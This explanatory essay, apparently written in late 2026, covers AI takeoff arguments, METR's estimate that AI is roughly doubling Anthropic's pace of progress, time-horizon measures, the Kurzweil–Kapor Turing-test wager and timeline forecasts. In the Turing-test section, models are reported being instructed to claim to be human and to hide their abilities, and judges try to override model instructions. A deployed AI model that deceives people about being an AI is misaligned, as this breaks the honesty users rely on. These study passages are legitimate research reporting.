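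He also cited the evolution of humans from apes, as he had in his arguments about the village idiot. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so there were simple changes that would have made them much better at both. AI companies do look for such changes, because useful products make money, so they are unlikely to leave many easy ones unused. This is a good answer to the comparison with apes, but the point about regulators is harder to answer. Christiano's forecast is about output, so it could fail even if AI itself improved gradually.

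Ord made another case for slow progress in July 2026, in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He thinks AI that improves AI will probably not cause an explosion, though he considers one a credible possibility. According to the interview's summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he doubts that programming is what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to choose experiments, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new designs, and he thought AI had not yet shown it could do these. If programming took half of researchers' time, a machine that did it instantly would only double their pace. Even if AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, research would speed up at most tenfold, because people would still do the last tenth at their old speed.

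Ord also thinks progress might level off as the problems become more complex, even if AI could completely replace human researchers. That would happen if r fell below 1.

Some later evidence counts against his view. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, or which next steps were worth taking. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, four months after the interview, also showed more originality than many people expected. But the conjecture was already famous, so Claude did not have to judge whether the question was interesting.

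Ord himself says that if AI advances mainly through small changes and testing, which he calls "hill climbing", growth could be explosive. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. His case therefore depends on how often the field needs a really new idea.

Ord also argues that, even if an intelligence explosion happens, an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre would be like a brilliant new graduate, with more potential than anyone but no job experience. He estimates that it might take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the work. Many copies could pool their experience, but they could not learn from events that had not happened yet, such as a future recession. Like Turing's child machine, the AI would look unimpressive at first only because it was inexperienced.

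### The case for fast progress

J. Storrs Hall, who named several stages of AI in 2007, told Alexander Kruel that one route from human-level AI to something much stronger was almost trivial. He said people could make 20,000 copies of the AI and organise them like a company such as Google or Apple, which would take money but no new technology.

By 2026 that number looked small. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models.

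Hall himself gave a good reply when he told Kruel that most scientific research consists of experiments and gathering data, so resources are its main limit, and more intelligence does not remove that limit. William Uther, another researcher Kruel interviewed, asked why a laboratory of fifty people, which is arguably cleverer than any one person, had not already designed a cleverer laboratory, and so on without limit. He allowed that this might be happening now. The comparison is not exact, because the owner of an AI could copy it overnight and a laboratory cannot do that with its best researcher. But 20,000 copies of one program would probably have the same blind spots, and Chan and colleagues accept that mediocre researchers, however many, may be unable to replace one genius.

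Faster hardware could also speed up a machine without any new ideas about intelligence. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work of designing faster computers. Ord gives an example in which the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4), at which point the speed would be infinite.

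Yudkowsky used a similar argument against Kurzweil's assumption that computing would keep improving at a steady rate after superintelligence arrived. Minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still took a year and a half to design the next generation of chips.

AI systems might design a new chip in a minute, but chip factories take years to build, and chipmakers have needed ever more researchers and money to keep improving chips at the same pace. This is why Eth and Davidson concentrate on software. A commenter on the 2014 post argued more modestly that ordinary hardware improvements would let a human-level AI run at twice human speed after 18 months, and that this alone would probably be enough for a slow intelligence explosion.

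Speed is also different from intelligence, since a machine with poor judgement would make its mistakes sooner if it ran faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) treats an explosion of speed separately from an explosion of intelligence.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the main cause of a fast takeoff would be a new idea. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and nobody has yet discovered. His evidence is that the human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a small genome. The same brain design lets people learn to farm, program and pilot robots.

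Byrnes expects that once somebody finds this method and gets impressive results from it, reaching superintelligence will take about 0 to 30 more person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the figure in the millions. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run a human-level AI. This kind of takeoff would not depend on AI improving itself, so the estimates of r would be almost irrelevant to it.

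One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes replies that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, such as putting wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out in 2025 that nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize.

That example now counts against another part of Byrnes's argument. He expected language models to be only helpful tools in the search for the new method, much like earlier research software, but a system that can outpace a mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis is more than a helpful tool. If systems like Claude helped to find his simple core, the discovery would be another result of AI doing AI research, which Byrnes acknowledges some people already expect.

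The brain shows that an efficient method of learning exists, but not that engineers could go from a rough version to a superhuman one in thirty person-years, which Byrnes himself calls a guess. Early versions of most inventions work badly for reasons that take a long time to discover. Still, nobody can give a good estimate of the chance that a method like this is waiting to be found, and sceptics should not treat it as zero.

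### Does a weak start make a fast takeoff less likely?

A very sudden takeoff is less likely if the first general AI is bad at AI research. People would have to keep doing the research at their own pace until the AI was good enough to help, so the weak stage would last about as long as ordinary progress needed. Progress after that would depend on r and on the supply of chips, neither of which depends on how stupid the first general AI was, so a long weak stage could still come before a very short strong one.

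A machine that is weak only because it is slow is a different case. Eth and Davidson consider an early AI that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thinking. Ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings of efficiency. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took six months, all ten would take 20 months at r = 2 and five years at r = 1. At r = 0.5 the model gives about 510 years, though human researchers and new chips would shorten that a great deal.

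If the first general AI is uneven, its weaknesses may hardly affect how fast it improves. A system could be excellent at programming but unable to run a household for a week, and the systems of 2026 are fairly close to this. Such a system could speed up AI research long before it stopped looking stupid elsewhere. Its weaknesses would slow the takeoff only where they affected that research, for example if it could not tell which experiments were worth running.

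A weak start is also some evidence about how AI improves. Christiano would expect several years of mediocre general systems, and such a period makes a sudden jump by those same systems less likely. It is much weaker evidence against Byrnes's scenario, because he expects the jump to come from a different kind of system, one that would seem unimpressive until shortly before it overtook everyone.

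## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most estimates of how fast AI could improve itself come from years when people did nearly all the research. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of it, and outsiders had started to measure the effect. The best evidence concerns one company, Anthropic, whose models seem to be improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, probably in large part because of AI.

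### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to its internal data. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test results for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

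METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team disagreed about the evidence.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so old and new models can share one scale. METR compared two slopes on it:

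acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

Anthropic was progressing an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), making about two years of progress at its old pace in one year. This estimate assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. The scales running from the village idiot to Einstein had the same problem.

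The answer also depends on the method of calculation. Bot Mutiny reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Much of the evidence comes from models the public has never used. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher one by adding data from newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone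 could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, rather than twice its old pace.

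Other causes probably mattered more at first. Anthropic interviewed the people involved in Mythos Preview, its model from spring 2026, and attributed the model's unusually large improvement to human researchers. Epoch AI found that on three of four measures, AI began improving two to three times faster when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People developed those models, so faster progress does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. But reasoning models appeared in 2024, within the period METR used as its baseline, so they cannot easily explain a further doubling after October 2025.

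METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index mostly covers work that is easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated changes in what models can do in practice. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of these limits changed several times during the project.

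Outsiders can't fully check METR's assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the assessment harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own work. That is a fair reason to withhold them, but it means the public must rely on METR's judgement. The index figures alone would justify less confidence that the pace has doubled.

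An earlier episode shows why outside access is useful. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said an overall figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed.

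### Google DeepMind's steady progress

By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also finds that AI is taking over some parts of the research while people remain involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and a bigger organisational effort.

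Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a similar point that month. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes him as saying Google was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Google co-founder Sergey Brin sounded more excited and said the company was starting the process.

On November 29, the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August. Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu also wants people to keep overseeing the process, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better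 AI* (2026).

AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than before. Progress tends to slow as the easy improvements run out, and AI can offset that slowdown. Suppose Google DeepMind's pace would have dropped by a quarter this year without AI, and AI made up the difference. Its index would have kept rising at the old rate, as the October report describes, and Kavukcuoglu would still be right to give AI much of the credit. METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, partly because of diminishing returns.

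AI may also help the two companies by different amounts. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on how much AI helps its developers, guesses that Google DeepMind's staff gain much less because their models are worse at programming and at working as agents, though they might be using Anthropic's models, in which case they could gain much more. Google has since released four versions of Gemini 4 that compete with the best models, so the guess may be out of date.

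Different measurements could also explain some of the gap, because each company uses its own index. An acceleration of 1.3, which METR considers possible for Anthropic, would be hard to distinguish from steady progress in a year of noisy scores. Kavukcuoglu's remark deserves the least weight here, because executives rarely play down their newest products in interviews. But it is consistent with the October report.

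### From faster coding to faster progress

Google's figures for the share of code that AI writes don't measure how fast AI research is going. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. By October, Pichai considered that number meaningless because AI influenced every part of the code that staff worked on. An engineer may spend as long checking a program written entirely by AI as it would have taken to write it by hand.

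When a company's staff work faster, its models can improve faster too, but by a smaller factor. An example with made-up but reasonable numbers shows how much smaller that factor can be.

Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time coding, and AI makes that part five times faster. A task that took 100 hours now takes 60 + 40/5 = 68, so staff work about 1.47 times as fast. If labour makes up a third of the input to research and computing power the rest, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the pace at which researchers find better methods rises to:

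1.47^(1/3) ≈ 1.14

Better methods are also only one source of progress, because companies keep building bigger models as well. If methods account for 70% of progress and the rest continues as before, the overall pace is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 1.14 ≈ 1.10

Making coding five times as fast speeds up overall progress by 10%. Even if AI did the coding instantly, overall progress would be only about 13% faster. *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar calculation, in which engineers work 1.6 times as fast but overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

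On the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace would require staff to be about 14 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a more generous conversion, in which a fourfold gain in staff speed makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author's best guess in April 2026 was that staff were working about 1.55 times as fast. If AI accounts for most of a doubling at Anthropic, either it now speeds up staff far more than that, or faster staff speed up progress much more than these calculations assume.

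In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In May, METR had also criticized an earlier staff survey as too small and too crudely worded to support Anthropic's conclusions.

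Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the number of lines and not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that the eightfold figure still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good as the old. One of his models gives coding and other work equal weight and lets more of one partly make up for less of the other:

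research output = code^½ × other work^½

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises to √8, or about 2.8, times its previous level. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. A commenter considered the opposite extreme, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, if coding used to take half of people's time, research could at most double, as in Ord's example of instant programming. Any code beyond twice the old amount would be wasted. Another commenter suggested that teams now try more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

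People can also overestimate how much AI helps them when they use it to do more of whatever it does quickly. An engineer who has AI draw ten charts in a minute may count the hours they would have taken by hand as time saved, even though nobody would have drawn them otherwise. A May 2026 survey by METR therefore distinguished speed from value to the respondent's team or managers. The median user of AI tools claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

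| What people measured | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's new code written by AI, April 2026 | 75% | Hindustan Times |
| Code per engineer per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021 to 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Productivity by Anthropic staff's own estimate, October 2026 | about 12 times | The Indian Express |
| Value of work by AI users' own estimate, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
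| Pace of Anthropic's progress on its index, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR |

Only the last row measures the progress of AI itself, and it doesn't separate AI's contribution from everything else.

### Trials with programmers

Researchers can avoid relying on people's impressions by randomly deciding when those people may use AI. METR has done this with experienced open-source programmers.

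METR's more recent trial ran into trouble because the programmers had come to depend on AI tools. In February 2026 METR reported that 30% to 50% of them were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but if the programmer keeps two of those five tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 19%. METR therefore thinks its result is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped, and expects the problem to get worse as the tools improve.

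In the earlier trial, from 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI, according to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%.

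Economists and machine-learning experts had also been badly wrong, predicting time savings of 39% and 38%. The METR researchers looked at 20 possible explanations, including the developers' experience with AI and their projects' high standards, and doubted that the trial's design was the main cause.

The trial is poor evidence about AI in December 2026, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and they already knew their projects thoroughly, so they had less to gain from help. But it is still a good reason to distrust the twelvefold figure, because the developers couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, even when they had just finished the work.

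### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, describes what models can do, not how much they help. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

METR devised this measure because models master most benchmarks too quickly for the scores to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR put tasks from different tests on one scale, based on how long they take people. One set has 66 small steps in software work that take between one and 30 seconds. Another has AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

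A curve then relates a model's chance of success to the human time, t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here H is the time horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives this model, from November 2025, a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. It reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. Those two points make k about 0.58, and the same curve predicts 99% success only for tasks of up to about seven seconds. That prediction is probably too pessimistic, since a curve with two parameters can't fit success rates well at every task length, but a five-hour horizon clearly doesn't mean that a model can reliably do five hours of work unsupervised.

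GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds in 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of just under 12 hours. That is about 14 doublings in seven years, or one every six months. At 80% success, the Mythos preview's horizon was just over three hours, nearly seven times that of Opus 4.5. These last two horizons are not exactly comparable, because METR changed its set of tasks in January, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones.

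METR originally estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from the January update that growth has risen to ten times a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027 because companies have been quickly moving computing power into reinforcement learning and can't keep increasing its share of the budget at that rate.

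The measure works less well for very long tasks. To find out whether a model has a horizon of one week, METR needs many tasks that take a week or more, and skilled people willing to do them so that it can time them. It already had too few long tasks in 2025. The upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. Once a model completes nearly every task in the set, METR cannot tell from the curve at what task length the model's success rate would fall to half. METR now describes the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

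The tasks are also mostly self-contained software problems with a clear end, so a long horizon is weak evidence that a model could do a whole job, as is a high score on the freelance projects.

The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, a speed-up of about 1.9 times, which is the same as METR's figure for Anthropic. But METR had noticed signs of faster doubling as early as 2024, when models could do very little research on their own, so something else must have caused at least part of the speed-up. The matching figures therefore don't confirm that AI is accelerating its own development.

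## How does the 2029 date look from December 2026?

Kurzweil has a good chance of winning his bet with Mitchell Kapor, but machines are unlikely to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2029. Some forecasters now expect AI that could replace the best AI researchers as early as 2027, though others think that is too soon.

### Can machines already pass the Turing test?

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reported that a language model had passed a three-party Turing test. Judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and the machine passed if they did no better than guessing which was which. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

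The researchers had told the model to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives the results by group and adds a study with 15-minute games. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to check that the judges could spot a weak machine.

| Share of games in which judges took the machine for the human | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
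|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without the persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen correctly conclude that the models still pass with more time. But with online workers, LLaMa-3.1 did nine points worse in the longer games, and ELIZA did ten points worse. The drop for LLaMa-3.1 could be chance, or it could mean that judges improve with time. The longer games lasted 15 minutes, far less than the two hours that each judge in the wager spends with each candidate.

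The judges also asked easy questions. In the five-minute studies, they made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either.

A Finnish experiment from May 2026 had much longer games, lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Judges did especially badly when they took colloquial language as a sign of a human, and were right in only two of 23 such exchanges.

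This is weaker evidence about long conversations than it looks. Each judge asked only about five questions, and also answered another judge's questions in the same session. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer, so judges could not use length to tell the two apart. And 36 games are too few to rule out that judges would identify the model correctly almost two-thirds of the time.

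The Finnish team let the model write its own instructions. It wrote that it should seem ordinary instead of intelligent, sometimes forget details, and avoid understanding everything too quickly. Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would have to hide some of its ability in order to pass.

Kapor expected questions about bodies and feelings to expose a machine, but the evidence so far is mostly against him. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because people have written so much about those experiences. However, Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A judge with a demanding hobby and two hours to discuss it might do much better than a student making small talk.

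### Who will win the bet?

The experiments do not settle the bet, because only a session held under the bet's rules counts. The final session is due in 2029, but *A Wager on the Turing Test* allows Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, to call an earlier one. Nobody appears to have announced one.

In 2014 Kurzweil rejected claims that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, although accepting them would have given him an easy win. He posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was, and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Such claims are much less dubious now. Even Gary Marcus says in *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* (Communications of the ACM) that language models "pretty arguably, do pass the Turing Test".

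The judges in the wager will probably be harder to fool. Kapor or his representative sits on the three-person committee that chooses them. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests last an hour or more, use experts in AI or psychology, and reward correct answers. Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he expects at least one blatant error per hour when talking to the best models, which would mean at least two in each two-hour interview. People make blatant errors too, so these would help the judges identify the machine only if they were of a kind that people don't make.

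Luck matters as well. Suppose the judges cannot tell the machine from the three human candidates, rank all four at random, and call whichever they rank lowest a machine. The machine's median rank is 3 or 4 half the time, and it then always passes. It also passes with a median of 2 if no more than one human has a higher median, which adds another 1/16:

chance of passing one trial = 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 ≈ 56%

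So a perfect imitation of a human would fail nearly half the time. A session has at least three trials, and the general rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. The committee's choice of that number could affect the result more than another year of progress in AI.

| The computer must pass | If judges cannot tell it from a human | If it beats each human 73% of the time, as GPT-4.5 did |
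|---|---|---|
| At least one of three trials | 92% | over 99% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 97% |
| All three | 18% | 72% |

(The last column uses a standard model of rankings, and both columns treat the trials as independent. GPT-4.5 got its 73% from five-minute chats, so a machine would find it harder to do as well in the wager.)

Forecasters at Metaculus still gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet in October 2025. Their question covers only the test in this bet, so an AI that could pass but never took it would not count. An 85% chance seems reasonable if the committee requires one or two passes, but too high if it requires three.

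Metaculus has a related question that does not depend on the bet, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* In an adversarial test, the judges try their hardest to identify the machine, and the human candidates to prove they are human. The median forecast moved from December 2028 in early 2025 to May 2029 that October, and forecasters did not expect the chance of a pass to reach 75% until October 2033. That is hard to reconcile with the 85% forecast for the wager by the end of 2029, unless forecasters think the wager's test is easier. All these figures are more than a year old and predate GPT-6 Astra.

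An anonymous trader on Manifold's prediction market *AGI When?* argued that Kurzweil should lose on a technicality because no company will train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. The experiments suggest that special training is unnecessary. The Finnish model was instructed to say it was human if anyone asked, and half the judges who reached a verdict believed it.

The 2029 date can look much less likely under a different test. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12% chance that before 2030 an AI would succeed when told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months.

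### High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)

In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. That milestone includes physical tasks, which are the best reason to think 2029 is too early.

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, and he has graded them every year since. The table gives some of them, from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

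| What would exist | Not before |
|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 |
| A robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van and puts it inside the front door | 2028 |
| Dexterous robot hands that anyone can buy | 2030 |
| An AI with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | 2030 |
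| An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 |

In mid-2026 Brooks marked the first three predictions as correct, about 18 months early. He had seen no reliable demonstration of a robot helping an old person with even one of those tasks. He says companies film humanoid robots on sets made to look like homes, with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. Waymo ran driverless taxis in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It would have to increase that number fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

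Waymo's cars also still need human help. Remote staff give them instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks had meant taxis that needed no such help, but he now counts Waymo's service anyway, which makes his prediction easier to disprove.

Brooks's record deserves some caution because he grades his own predictions, as Kurzweil did. A prediction that something will not happen before a certain year can also fail only by being too pessimistic, so anyone who chose late enough dates would look good for decades. But Brooks also predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, and he admits he was too optimistic about several of them. In 2018, for example, he thought regular tourist flights to the edge of space would begin by 2026.

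The mouse prediction is the most interesting one for 2029. Brooks uses "ongoing existence" to mean that no day repeats another, whereas he says every day is a repeat for current AI systems. This is close to the ability to learn and remember, which Astra would need to meet stricter definitions of AGI. If a developer solves that problem before 2030, part of Brooks's prediction will fail, though people might then argue about what counts as the level of a mouse.

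For HLMI to arrive by 2029, machines would have to do all the physical work listed in the table cheaply, years before Brooks expects. Very capable AI could speed up robot design, but companies would still have to build the robots in large numbers and test them in real homes. HLMI by 2029 therefore looks unlikely, even if AI masters office work next year.

### AI that could replace the best researchers

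The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its dates several times since it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 was the year it had thought most likely when it published, and that its median dates had been somewhat later.

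That December it moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now "around 2030".

Then the dates started to get earlier again.

| Published | What would exist | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI, as in the scenario | The group | 2027 the most likely year |
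| December 2025 | Superintelligence | The group's model | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors | likely in 2027 |

The table covers three different milestones, so it overstates how much the group has changed its mind. An automated coder exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system, which a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the forecast for the same milestone by about a year and a half.

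By August the group had become dissatisfied with using METR's time horizons to predict the automated coder, because nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to do before it can replace programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. They estimated how quickly the speed-up minus one doubles. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling makes them twice as fast and the next makes them three times as fast.

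METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use it to calculate that, by historical standards, progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. They say this speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

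They then tried several ways of extending the trends:

- Extending the recent growth in the models' "research taste", roughly their judgement about which research to do, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Running the group's full model, and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

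The agreement between these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because they all rely heavily on evidence about one company. METR's 2025 trial with programmers suggests that the staff estimates are especially doubtful. The full model also needs caution, because if something a model gave less than a 4% chance then seems to happen, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

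The measurement is also uncertain, and Anthropic's total acceleration could be only 1.3 times, at the low end of METR's range. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speedup from AI would be about 1.24 times, close to the 1.2 that the group uses for May 2026 in one version of its forecast. There would then be much less reason to change the date.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting to the report, and points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot. His view seems to fit the evidence better than a confident forecast of 2027.

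By contrast, Taylor Lunt (2025), a programmer and blogger, predicted in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that by the end of 2027 AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. Lunt also expected broad agreement that language models had stopped improving much.

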